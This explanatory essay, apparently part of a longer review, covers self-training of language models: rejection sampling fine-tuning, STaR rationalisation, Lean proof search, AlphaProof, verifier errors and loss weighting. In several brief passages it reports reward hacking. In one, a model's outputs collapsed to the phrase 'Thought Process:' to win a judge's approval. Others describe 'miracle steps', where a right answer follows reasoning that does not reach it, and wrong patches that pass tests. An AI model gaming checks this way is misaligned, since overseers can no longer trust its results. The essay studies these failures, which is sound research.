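
With pooling, a model also learns from other models' outputs. LLaMA-7B gained 7.6 points when it trained on the pool instead of its own samples, and some of that gain may come from imitating the stronger 13B models. LLaMA 2-13B, the strongest of the four, gained only 0.6 points. But the 33B model gained two points from answers written entirely by weaker models, so imitating stronger models can't explain its gain. A 65B model gained nothing, scoring 59.0 per cent with the pool and 59.3 after ordinary SFT.

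### Writing the reasoning from a known answer

Drawing more samples, raising the temperature and using other models help only if at least one attempt is correct. When every attempt at a question fails, that question adds no verified answers to the training data. Zelikman and colleagues found that STaR stopped improving once it could solve no new training questions. To get past this point, they added the hints described in the previous section, a technique they call rationalisation.

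Hinted reasoning that ends in the right answer goes into the training set without the hint, as though the model had found it unaided.

The benefit of a hint depended on how much it revealed about the working. In the addition task, the hint contains the digits the working must produce. Accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1 per cent to 32 per cent after one round. Without hints, the model had to do well on numbers of one length before it improved on the next. On CommonsenseQA, hinted reasoning covered a further 8.5 per cent of the training questions. On GSM8K it covered only 1.2 per cent more, probably because a final number reveals little about the steps that lead to it.

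Ordinary sampling draws reasoning r from p(r|x), where x is the question. Rationalisation draws it from p(r|x, y), where y is the correct answer, given as a hint. If the model followed the rules of probability exactly, rationalisation would produce the same distribution as rejection sampling. The hint would then avoid many failed attempts on a hard question, but A would still be 300 times as likely as D. A real model may not follow those rules when given a hint, so the ratio could shift in either direction.

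STaR also gives a hint only after the first attempt has failed. On the invented question, greedy decoding would most likely produce method A, unless a single wrong answer were more probable. That answer would pass, so the model would never see a hint, and B, C and D would stay out of the training set. Rationalisation as Zelikman and colleagues used it therefore mainly adds more questions to the training set and does little to find other methods for questions the model can already answer.

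Rationalisation also weakens the check. Comparing final answers normally removes a lot of bad reasoning, because bad reasoning tends to end in a wrong answer, but a model that has seen the answer can write almost anything and then copy it. Singh and colleagues report that in preliminary experiments rationalisation substantially increased the number of solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning, and they left it out of ReST-EM.

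Researchers still give a model the known answer and have it write the reasoning when sampled answers are hard to check. In *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on separate skills and then used rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT) to teach them to combine these skills. Some of the tasks involved open-ended writing, such as a sentence that uses two given literary or rhetorical devices. They used this method for those tasks because a known answer is little help in judging a different sentence. The model can then train on reasoning that no human wrote, but not on sentences that differ from the known answer.

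### Searching for proofs step by step

Checking is much stricter in formal mathematics. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, so it rejects a proof with a mistake in the middle even if the final line is correct. Lean also shows what remains to be proved after each step, which makes it possible to search for a proof one step at a time.

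*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) applied expert iteration to Lean at OpenAI. The model had 774 million parameters and wrote tactics, which are commands that carry out one step of a proof. The search program picked an unfinished state, giving priority to those that the same model estimated were closest to a complete proof. It then sampled eight tactics from the model, ran them in Lean and added the resulting states to its list. It repeated this up to 512 times per attempt.

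Searching step by step can reach rarer proofs than writing each proof in one go. If a proof has five tactics, each with probability 0.1, the model would write the whole proof in one go only once in 100,000 attempts. With eight tries at each step, the right tactic appears with probability 1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57, so all five appear with probability 0.57⁵, or about 6 per cent. This assumes that the search always continues from the right states, so the length estimates matter.

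In each round the group collected every proof found so far, removed duplicate steps, and fine-tuned the starting model on the remaining steps and the human proofs. The first set of questions was about 25,000 theorems from mathlib, Lean's main library, all with human proofs. The model proved 67.8 per cent of them in the first round and 76.0 per cent in the ninth. By then it had written more than 90 per cent of its training data. Its success rate for a single attempt on theorems it hadn't trained on rose from 56.3 to 62.6 per cent.

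Some of the model's proofs use a different method from the human one, and Polu and colleagues print three of them next to the originals. One theorem states that multiplying the inverses of several numbers gives the inverse of their product. The human proof separately handles the case where one of the numbers is zero, then cancels factors. The model's proof uses induction, adding one number at a time, and is undoubtedly a valid alternative.

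The model's proofs also have a recognisable style. It often proves a whole inequality with one of Lean's automatic tactics and a few well-chosen hints, where a person would break the problem into parts. It leaves useless steps in the proof too, which people rarely do.

We can't tell how common new methods were from three printed examples, and the group gives no count of methods per theorem. The search also favored short proofs, which put valid but longer methods at a disadvantage. The average proof length for the theorems it proved fell from 4.8 to 4.0 steps over the nine rounds.

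### Learning from easier questions

The most important experiment by Polu and colleagues used questions without proofs. A program combined well-known inequalities to generate 5,600 others, 800 at each of seven levels of depth. People wrote proofs for only 100 separate, easy examples. The group compared expert iteration with a version that kept searching but never retrained the model.

Expert iteration eventually proved only six of the 800 inequalities at the deepest level, but search without training proved none. The formula at the start of this section doesn't account for this gain because it assumes that p stays fixed. Training on proofs of easier inequalities changed the probability of harder proofs that the model had never written, and a few became likely enough for sampling to find.

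This works only if easier questions exist. Polu and colleagues also wrote out 327 school-level problems in Lean by hand, and the model proved only 100 of them. They think the set had too few problems of intermediate difficulty. The full run took about 2,000 days of computing on a single A100 graphics processor.

Google DeepMind later used the same idea on a far larger scale in its AlphaProof system (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). AlphaProof began with about 300,000 proof steps from human work. A language model then translated roughly one million ordinary mathematics problems into 80 million Lean statements. Many translations differed from the original problems, but this did no harm because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove them. It searched for proofs, Lean checked them, and the network learned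 from the results. This is reinforcement learning rather than plain fine-tuning on accepted answers, since the network also learns to predict how difficult each state is.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variants, such as simpler or more general ones, and trained on those before trying the original problem again. Hubert and colleagues tested this on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A search using 12 hours of processor time per problem solved 43.7 per cent. Training on variants raised this to 58.3 per cent but took 500 processor-days per problem. As with the inequalities, learning from related problems found proofs that a long search had missed, although here it also used far more processor time than the search.

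At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems outside geometry after two to three days of this training on each. One was the hardest problem of the competition, which only five contestants solved. Experts had translated the problems into Lean just after their release, so there were no human Lean proofs to copy. But AlphaProof earned more reward for shorter proofs, and its objective didn't favour finding a second proof of the same theorem.

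More recent provers also learn from their failed attempts. *Compile to Compress* (2026) describes a model that revises its last failed proof until Lean accepts it or the budget runs out. The successful revisions become training examples, alongside proofs that worked the first time. The training set can therefore include proofs that the model could hardly ever write in one attempt, because the model only has to get from one draft to the next.

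Current general-purpose models can find new proofs without any such training on the problem. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran language models in a simple loop of editing a Lean file, reading the error messages and summarising what they had learned. In this loop, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol settled eight of 236 problems that a public collection of conjectures listed as open. If those listings are right, these are the clearest examples of valid answers that no human had written. In the same loop, the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Flash proved 43 of 100 advanced algebra problems, compared with a published 34 for Leanstral 1.5, a model specialised for Lean.

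Moalla and colleagues also found, in tests on five open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, that continuing one attempt could be more efficient than starting again several times. An attempt that uses error messages can improve its chances as it goes, whereas independent samples all have the same small chance of success. One successful attempt went through 1,123 rounds of summarising and continuing.

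The h1 loop doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model is no more likely to find these proofs the next time. Fine-tuning the model on them would be the remaining step of expert iteration. The results therefore show how far a search can go beyond human answers, but not how much of what it finds a model would retain after training.

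## What the verifier lets through and what it wrongly rejects

Sampling can produce a valid method that no human wrote, but the method enters the training set only if the verifier accepts it. The ideal round in the invented example had an error-free verifier. Real verifiers discard some correct answers (false rejections) and keep some wrong ones (false acceptances).

### What each check counts as the same answer

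A verifier has to accept many different texts for one question, or only copies of the demonstration would pass. Common checks differ in what must match.

| Check | What has to match | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer match | The result in the answer key | The whole method |
| Unit tests | Outputs on the tested inputs | The code, and its behaviour on all other inputs |
| Proof checker | The formal statement | Any steps that prove it |
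| Model judge with a reference | Whatever the judge's instructions ask it to compare | Depends on the instructions |
| Majority vote | The most common result among the samples | The whole method |

A final-answer match doesn't check the reasoning, so solutions using methods A, B, C and D have an equal chance of passing if the result is in a form the program recognises. A solution with bad reasoning also passes if it ends in the right number.

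Unit tests also accept new methods. Both Karel programs from the first section pass on the specified grid, but so would a program that fails on every other grid. Adding tests catches such programs but can also reject correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning. In one study, a larger set of tests rejected programs that the original tests had passed, but only about half of the rejected programs were wrong. In another, tests that a language model wrote to repair weak ones were defective and rejected the reference solution 61.9 per cent of the time.

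Proof checkers are the least likely verifiers to reject a valid alternative solution, because Lean accepts any proof whose steps follow. They may still let wrong answers through if the formal statement doesn't express the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translated ordinary answers into Lean before proving them, and about 15 per cent of the answers it accepted were wrong.

### Judges that see a reference solution

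If a judging model compares only final results, the solution method still doesn't affect the verdict. Some judges see a whole reference solution, though, which can help them find errors. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, observe that a model often misses the flaw in its own solution but finds it when shown a correct one, because it can compare the two instead of solving the problem. They trained a verifier to give the same feedback without the reference. On very hard science questions, revising answers with this feedback raised accuracy from 1.5 to 21.0 per cent.

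Comparing answers with a reference can also bring back a preference for the demonstration. If the reference uses method B, a correct answer by method C differs from it at almost every step. The judge must then decide whether each difference is a mistake, so it has to work through the problem after all. Suppose, using made-up acceptance rates, that it accepts every correct answer that uses B but only half of those that use another method. B's share of the accepted answers rises from 30 to 46 per cent, level with A's, and C's falls from 9.8 to 7.5 per cent. Wu and Raghunathan's experiments test whether the feedback helps a model solve problems, not how often a judge rejects an unfamiliar method.

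Careful instructions may reduce the bias. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write a marking scheme for each problem, meant to credit any valid method. They then trained a smaller model to mark solutions with these schemes. They warn that this marker stays fixed while the model it marks improves, so it may undervalue new but valid reasoning.

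### Voting among the samples

Majority vote needs no answer key. The developer finds the most common final result among the samples and keeps the answers that reach it. This favours the result the model is most likely to produce, whether or not it is right.

The vote can still accept rare methods. If all four methods in the invented example lead to the same number, that number has a combined probability of 0.50, and even D passes. But some questions have several right answers, such as a request for any number with a given property. If each method produced a different valid number, A's would be the most common, with a probability of 0.30 (assuming that no single wrong answer is more common), and the vote would reject B, C and D.

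When the most common result is wrong, the vote rejects every correct answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which this happened on 26 per cent of a 500-problem sample from MATH and 73 per cent of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Sampling more answers doesn't necessarily help. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) found problems on which a model often failed, giving nearly the same wrong answer each time.

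Majority vote looks much better in another study in the survey, where it judged 92 per cent of individual samples correctly at the start of training, although only 37 per cent of the majority answers were right. When the majority answer was wrong, most wrong samples differed from it, so the vote correctly rejected them. This helps reinforcement learning that also learns from rejected answers, but RFT trains only on accepted answers, which are all wrong when the majority is wrong.

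A little outside checking can correct much of this. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a Lean proof had to confirm the majority answer before it counted. Across nine benchmarks, three models trained this way had about the same average scores as when they were trained with known answers. One of them averaged 35.40 per cent, compared with 35.56 per cent with known answers.

### Both errors in the invented example

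Suppose method C often gives an angle in radians while the answer key uses degrees, so the checker rejects 40 per cent of C's correct answers. C's accepted probability falls from 0.049 to 0.0294, and the total accepted probability falls from 0.50 to 0.4804. Now suppose the checker accepts every correct answer but also passes 4 per cent of the wrong ones, because they reach the right number by faulty reasoning. These add 0.02 to the total.

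| Share of accepted answers | Perfect verifier | Rejects 40% of C | Accepts 4% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 62.4% | 57.7% |
| B | 30% | 31.2% | 28.8% |
| C | 9.8% | 6.1% | 9.4% |
| D | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 0 | 3.8% |

The false rejections cut C's share by more than a third, and most of what it loses goes to A and B. The training set also contains twenty flawed answers for every one that uses method D, because of the false acceptances.

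The effect of false rejections depends on whether the checker rejects correct answers from some methods more often than others. If it rejected 40 per cent of the correct answers from each of the four methods, each method's share of the kept answers would be the same as with a perfect checker. The developer would only need more samples, about 5,000 instead of 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance of keeping at least one answer that uses D.

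### How often checkers reject correct answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three common rule-based checkers on answers to questions from four mathematics datasets. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each answer right or wrong, and its labels agreed closely with human judgements on a sample of 1,000. More than 99 per cent of the answers that passed the checkers had the right result. But the checkers rejected 14 per cent of correct answers on average, and 22 per cent on one of the harder datasets. Such rules can fail to match 0.5π with 90°, or 3 hours with 180 minutes. The checkers rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, which solve questions with more complicated answers.

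In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had two language models review 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had marked wrong. Both models judged 38.5 per cent of the answers correct, and a manual check of 200 of these found one mistake. This figure is a share of rejected answers, so it is compatible with a checker that rejects 14 per cent of correct answers. If a model gets 80 per cent of questions right and the checker rejects 14 per cent of its correct answers, about 36 per cent of the rejected answers are correct.

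The checker rejected every correct answer to some questions. Early in a reinforcement learning run, it found no correct answer to 50 per cent of the questions, while the reviewing models found none for only 35 per cent. RFT would drop the 15 per cent of questions that make up the difference, even though the model had solved them.

Verifiers reject many correct answers for trivial reasons. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 known answers in ways that can't change their meaning and fed them to four checkers, which accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent. For one widely used program in its default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93 per cent of the failures, and a full stop at the end could be enough for a rejection. Xin also found that one checker systematically accepted wrong answers because it allowed a relative error of one in 10,000. When the right answer was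 10,000, it accepted 10,001. The audit shows how fragile the checkers are, but it doesn't measure how many answers a training run would lose, because models don't produce all these variants equally often.

Xu et al. and Xin both classify rejections by how the answer is written, so their categories don't show how often a particular method leads to a rejection. A method may plausibly lead to more rejections if it tends to produce answers in an unusual form, as C does in the example.

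One way to reduce wrong rejections is to keep a fast rule-based checker and send the answers it rejects to a small language model, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes. Huang and colleagues used a similar combination in reinforcement learning, and average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks was 2.3 points higher than with rules alone.

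Model judges also reject correct answers, and may do so where correct answers are already scarce. Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier working without a reference answer rejected 0.6 per cent of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49 per cent of correct answers to the hardest quarter.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning even without the answer hints that STaR used. Mang and colleagues had four people examine such solutions from a four-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to get the final answer right. The most common fault was applying an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by x without ruling out zero. Another was what the group calls a miracle step, where the correct result appears after reasoning that doesn't lead to it.

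Some miracle steps probably come from remembered answers, which a final-answer check rewards as much as derived ones. When the model had to answer without any working, its 64 most likely answers included the right one for 83 per cent of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63 per cent of those whose solutions had other faults.

These faults are a particular problem in the search for rare methods. By Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgement, 1,024 attempts at each 2024 AIME problem produced a right answer with sound reasoning for only 26.7 per cent of the problems. The score was 31.2 points higher when only the final answer counted, so for more than half of the problems the model seemed to have solved, none of its right answers had sound reasoning. An answer that passes once in a thousand attempts could come from a valid method like D or from faulty reasoning that happens to reach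 the right answer, and checking only the final answer can't distinguish the two.

Larger models also make these errors. Mang and colleagues gave 32 problems to leading models of 2025. GPT-5 gave 29 right answers, 4 of them with faulty reasoning, and o4-mini gave 25, 12 of them with faulty reasoning. They chose these problems because the small model had solved them only by faulty reasoning, so the rates on ordinary problems are probably lower.

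Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, also had people check solutions from 2024 models step by step. On harder benchmarks, a larger share of the correct answers came with faulty reasoning. Model size did not reliably predict this share, which was lower on AIME problems for a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters than for a general model with 70 billion. The researchers point out that self-training with a final-answer filter adds these flawed solutions to the training data, where they mainly teach the model the answers.

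Marking the reasoning can help. When Mang and colleagues used their marking schemes as the reward in reinforcement learning, miracle steps fell by 71 per cent and the score for sound solutions on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.7 to 62.6 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes and judged these results, but a comparison with human markers found no sign that it favoured the new model.

### Which error does more harm to valid alternatives

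False acceptances seem to lower overall accuracy more than false rejections do. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers randomly flipped the results of unit tests while training a model to write code. At the same overall strength of the training signal, the model scored 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections. With accurate tests, it scored 20.8.

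For valid methods that the demonstrations leave out, the order can reverse, and false rejection can do more harm than false acceptance if it singles out one method. Accepting wrong answers lowers the share of every correct method by the same fraction, so the ratio of A to C stays the same. Rejecting only correct answers that use C reduces C's share relative to A's, and a verifier that rejected every answer using C would prevent the model from learning it, however many samples the developer drew. This comparison comes from arithmetic, not from a training experiment.

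False acceptances do more harm when developers merge near-copies, as Yuan and colleagues did. Among 100 sampled answers to the invented question, about two flawed answers would pass, along with valid answers that use three distinct methods. Keeping the two flawed answers and one answer for each valid method would raise the flawed share of the accepted set from 3.8 per cent to about 40 per cent.

Training can also make false acceptances more common. Some judges accept an answer because it opens with a phrase that sounds like reasoning. In one reinforcement learning run that Gupta and Joshi cite, 94 per cent of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". A single round of RFT is less prone to this problem because the samples come from a model that hasn't yet trained on the judge's verdicts.

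### Valid approaches inside failed attempts

Even a perfect verifier discards useful work if it judges only whole answers. Suppose the model starts method D once in 100 attempts but carries it out correctly only one time in ten. The probability of a correct answer using D is then 0.001, as in the example. In 100 samples, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one starts D, but only a 9.5 per cent chance that at least one carries it out correctly.

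Filtering whole answers also favours methods with fewer steps. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of being right, a four-step method succeeds 66 per cent of the time and a ten-step method 35 per cent. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), people marked every step of 200 model solutions to difficult open-ended mathematics problems and found 58 per cent of the steps correct. One model, Claude Sonnet 4, got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were fully correct.

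In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the good steps from failed attempts to fix software. In each attempt, a model reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps. A critic, Claude Sonnet 4, labelled each step. Training left the harmful steps out of the loss but kept them in the text the model reads, so that it could learn to recover from a mistake without learning to make it.

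The student, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, learned from a stronger teacher model's attempts, not its own. The group used 5,000 successful attempts and 5,000 failed ones. They tested the student on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model's code changes must pass hidden tests.

| Training data | Solved per attempt | Solved at least once in seven attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts only (RFT) | 30.9% | 45.8% |
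| Failed attempts only | 28.5% | 42.3% |
| Both, unfiltered | 28.5% | 43.8% |
| Both, harmful steps masked in failed attempts | 32.2% | 45.8% |
| Both, harmful steps masked in all attempts | 29.4% | 41.2% |

Masking in failed attempts gained 3.7 points over unfiltered training, 1.3 more than the 2.4 gained by plain RFT. The last column matters more for coverage, and the two methods are equal there. The student became more reliable but didn't solve a larger share of the problems in seven tries.

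Failed attempts contain a lot worth learning. Fine-tuning on them alone raised the student's score from 7.0 to 28.5 per cent. However, the critic was poor at identifying which steps to keep. On 444 steps that people had labelled, it flagged only 28 per cent of the harmful ones.

The instructions also told the critic to imagine the shortest correct solution and compare each step with it, so it could mark a valid but longer approach as harmful. This may be why the score fell to 29.4 per cent when Slinko and colleagues also masked steps in the successful attempts, though they didn't test that explanation.

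Gupta and Joshi report that an automated search found patches that were known to be wrong but passed the tests for 28.5 per cent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it sampled. An advantage of 1.3 points on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one method produces more correct fixes.

Deng and colleagues use whole failed attempts in their method, TrajFusion. They drew 16 solutions per problem from a teacher, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and trained other models on the results. Each training example can contain several wrong solutions followed by a correct one, separated by a short remark that the previous attempt needs rethinking. The number of wrong solutions grows with the teacher's error rate and the number of different wrong answers it gave. If the teacher made no mistakes, the example is the same as in RFT.

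With 15,000 problems, TrajFusion beat RFT by an average of 6.1 points on six benchmarks for LLaMA3-8B and 3.0 for DeepSeekMath-7B. With 100,000 problems, the gains fell to about 3 and 2 points. Wrong solutions with different final answers helped more than repeated versions of the same error.

This may still do little for a valid method that failed because of a slip. Suppose the wrong solution used C but made an arithmetic error, and the correct one used A. The example then shows the model switching from C to A, when it only needed to fix the arithmetic. TrajFusion also leaves out every problem for which all 16 attempts failed, so a promising approach to one of those problems is lost, as it is in RFT.

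## How the kept answers are weighted against one another

The effect of a verified answer on the model depends on its weight in the loss. In the ideal round described earlier, every valid method doubles in probability, so method A stays twice as likely as B and 300 times as likely as D.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that training should aim for exactly this filtered distribution, because it keeps every correct solution the model could already write.

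Multiplying the probability of every correct answer by the same factor still raises some far more than others. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prove that each correct answer gains in proportion to its starting probability, so A gains 0.30 and D gains 0.001. They call this reinforcement bias and count it as a cause of lost diversity, but on its own it leaves the mix of correct answers unchanged. The mix changes because a correct answer earns a reward only if the model happens to sample it, an effect they call selection bias.

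The choice of loss also determines which errors are penalised only lightly when the model can't match the target exactly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions depends on which comes first. RFT minimises the forward version, which averages over the target's answers and becomes infinite if the model gives any of them zero probability. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model uses a slightly softened target and minimises the reverse version, which averages over the model's own answers.

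In the invented example, a model that always uses A has an infinite forward divergence from the filtered distribution but a reverse divergence of only 0.51. A model that uses all four methods in the right proportions but makes mistakes 1 per cent of the time has a forward divergence of 0.01 and an infinite reverse divergence. RFT should therefore favour a model that gives a few wrong answers over one that drops a method it was trained on. Kruszewski and colleagues built a loss that can be set anywhere between the forward and reverse divergences and tested it on Lean proofs. Settings near the forward divergence gave the highest pass@256, and those near the reverse gave the highest pass@1.

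### Why fresh samples favour the leading answer

The 2:1 ratio of A to B holds only if the model fully fits a fixed set of filtered answers. Reinforcement learning, which keeps drawing new samples from the model as it changes, can favour A over B even when both earn the same reward.

If training can change each answer's raw score, or logit, separately, each correct sample acts like the demonstration in the first section. Its logit rises in proportion to one minus its probability, and every other answer's logit falls in proportion to that answer's probability. These changes add up to zero, as *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) points out.

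One sample of A therefore raises A's logit by 0.70 units, and one sample of B raises B's by 0.85. Each sample of B has a slightly larger effect, but A appears twice as often. A's average change is 0.30 × 0.70 from its own samples, minus 0.20 × 0.30 from samples of the other correct methods, which comes to 0.15. B's is 0.15 × 0.85 − 0.35 × 0.15 = 0.075. In general, the average change in the logit z of a correct answer i is

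$$\Delta z_i \propto p_i\,(1 - Z)$$

where pᵢ is the answer's current probability and Z is the chance that any one attempt is correct. C's logit rises by 0.0245 and D's by 0.0005.

An answer gains probability only if its logit rises faster than the probability-weighted average rise across all logits. That average starts at 0.055. A and B are above it and C is below it, so C loses probability from the first update, although the verifier accepts it every time.

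The next table shows the effect of these updates until 90 per cent of answers are correct. As in the temperature example, there are 50 different wrong answers, each starting with probability 0.01. The calculation uses average updates in very small steps, so it leaves out random variation from sampling.

| Answer | At the start | Fixed filtered set, fitted fully | Fresh samples, at 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
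| A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.060 |
| C | 0.049 | 0.098 | 0.012 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| All wrong answers | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 |

With fresh samples, A ends up 14 times as likely as B. B's probability rises at first but later falls to less than half its starting value.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) shows that the standard objective gives the same top score to any mix of correct answers, whether the model always uses A or splits its answers evenly. Once every answer is correct, the average update is zero and the mix stops changing. A dominates because of the updates made before that point, not because the objective favors it.

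Lochab and colleagues prove that the gap widens under group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each sampled answer against the average of its batch. The expected change in the logarithm of the ratio between two correct answers' probabilities is proportional to the difference between those probabilities, so the more probable answer tends to move further ahead. In their small simulation with three correct outputs, the one that started ahead took most of the probability. When all three started equal, random differences in sampling decided which one came to dominate. Like the calculation above, the simulation gave each output its own score. In a language model, answers share parameters, so an update on A may also raise the probability of B.

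RFT starts in the same direction. Fitting the model to the fixed filtered set changes each logit by the target probability minus the current one, which is initially 0.30 for A and 0.15 for B. In the example, the ratio of A to B rises from 2 to about 2.7 partway through training, then returns to 2 as A's updates shrink near its target of 0.60 and B catches up. Stopping early would therefore keep some of the extra preference for A.

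### Three losses for a set of found solutions

A developer can also store each solution once and choose the weights directly, so that the number of times a solution was sampled no longer matters. Three losses do this in different ways. With Pᵢ for the model's current probability of solution i, they are

$$L_{\text{equal}} = -\sum_i \log P_i \qquad L_{\text{marginal}} = -\log \sum_i P_i \qquad L_{\beta} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_i P_i^{\,\beta}$$

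The first is ordinary SFT on every stored solution. The second is the marginal likelihood, which depends only on the solutions' total probability. The third is a smoothed form of the second, with β between 0 and 1. In each case, an update is a weighted sum of pushes towards the stored solutions, and for the last two losses the weight of solution i is

$$w_i = \frac{P_i^{\,\beta}}{\sum_j P_j^{\,\beta}}$$

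Setting β to 1 gives the marginal likelihood, and as β approaches 0 the weights become equal. If the store contains A, B and C, the initial weights are:

| Loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| β-smoothed, β = 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Marginal likelihood | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The marginal likelihood starts with the same proportions as the filtered set. But it recalculates the weights from the current model at every update, whereas RFT's proportions stay fixed until the next batch. For a single question, a marginal-likelihood update is the reinforcement learning update multiplied by a positive number, so A pulls ahead in the same way. The other two losses reach their minimum only when the three solutions each have a probability of one third. Smoothing with β = 0.25 therefore also leads to an even split, but pushes towards it more weakly.

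The smoothed form comes from Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017), in *From Language to Programs*. They trained small neural networks to turn instructions about moving people, shapes or liquids into short programs. The training data included the final arrangement but not the program. On average, at least 1,600 programs produced the right arrangement for each example, and almost all of them were incorrect translations of the instructions.

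Many of the wrong programs were short and so started with a higher probability. If a wrong program is 100 times as probable as the right one, training on the marginal likelihood gives the wrong one about 99 per cent of the weight. In an example from Guu and colleagues, a model trained this way gave one such program a probability of 0.887. A model trained with equal weights and a more random search spread its probability over several programs, including correct ones.

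Equal weights also increase the influence of rare wrong programs. Guu and colleagues suggest that this may do limited harm because a phrase is interpreted consistently in correct programs across many examples, so their effects on the model reinforce one another, while the effects of wrong programs follow no consistent pattern and may cancel out.

No single value of β was best on every task. After five instructions, equal weighting was right 42.4 per cent of the time on the task about people, compared with 33.5 per cent for marginal likelihood. On the task about shapes, equal weighting scored lower, at 23.5 against 34.3 per cent, and on the task about liquids the two were close. Guu and colleagues suggest starting with a low β, while the model's probabilities are a poor guide, and raising it towards 1 as the model improves.

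### An early test on mathematics problems

Ni and colleagues compared the three losses in 2022, before most of the work on RFT for language models. They used versions of GPT-Neo, an open model, with 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters. The models wrote short Python programs to solve word problems from GSM8K and MathQA. Both models are tiny and weak by current standards, but the experiment is still useful because it changes only the weighting.

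Each question had a buffer of solutions that initially held the human one. Every time the question came up in training, the model wrote one program for it. If the program produced the right answer and wasn't already in the buffer, it was added and stayed there. The GSM8K run passed through the data 145 times, so the model made about 145 attempts at each question.

Ni and colleagues decided which programs were new by comparing their syntax trees, which represent the structure of code without its spacing or comments. They also limited the number of lines, based on the human solution, to exclude programs padded with steps such as multiplying by 1. In early tests, leaving trivial variants in the buffer made performance much worse. But the line limit may also exclude a valid method that needs more steps.

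The buffer could also store the beginnings of failed programs. The researchers ran each program one line at a time and recorded the values of its variables. If the values after a line matched those at any point in a known solution, the program up to that line counted as partly correct. In later attempts, the model could start from a stored beginning and write only the rest. This helps with approaches that whole-answer filtering discards, but only if their intermediate values match those of a solution already in the buffer.

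On held-out GSM8K problems, the larger model's pass@100 rose from 35.5 per cent with the human solutions alone to 44.5 per cent with the buffer and equal weights. Of its 100 samples per problem, 30.5 per cent were unique, up from 20.8. On MathQA, pass@80 rose from 27.6 to 36.2 per cent. Pass@1 didn't improve. Ni and colleagues expected this, since training on several solutions mainly makes the samples more varied and does little to improve the model's single most likely answer.

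They compared the losses on GSM8K with the smaller model. The counts of complete solutions in this table include the human one.

| Loss | Partly correct programs used? | Complete solutions per question | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solution only | – | 1 | 7.4% | 22.7% |
| Marginal likelihood | No | 1.48 | 6.9% | 23.7% |
| β-smoothed, β = 0.25 | No | 1.57 | 7.5% | 27.3% |
| Equal weight | No | 1.76 | 7.6% | 32.3% |
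| Marginal likelihood | Yes | 1.40 | 5.5% | 18.7% |
| β-smoothed, β = 0.25 | Yes | 1.62 | 7.2% | 27.9% |
| Equal weight | Yes | 2.00 | 7.5% | 35.0% |

### Why equal weighting won

The human solution is in the buffer from the beginning, so the model has already learned it by the time it finds a second one. Suppose the model gives the human solution a probability of 0.9 and a newly found solution 0.01. The marginal likelihood gives the new solution about 1 per cent of the weight, so the model hardly learns from it. Smoothing with β = 0.25 gives it 25 per cent, and equal weighting gives it half.

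Equal weighting also improves the search for new solutions. A model that has learned a second solution samples more widely and finds a third more easily. When partly correct programs were included, the model found an average of one new complete solution per question with equal weighting, compared with 0.40 with the marginal likelihood.

When partly correct programs were included, training with the marginal likelihood loss worked less well than training on human solutions alone. The beginning of a program is always at least as probable as the complete program, because each further token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one. A loss that gives more weight to probable items can therefore put most of its weight on an unfinished program. Ni and colleagues suggest this as the reason for the drop.

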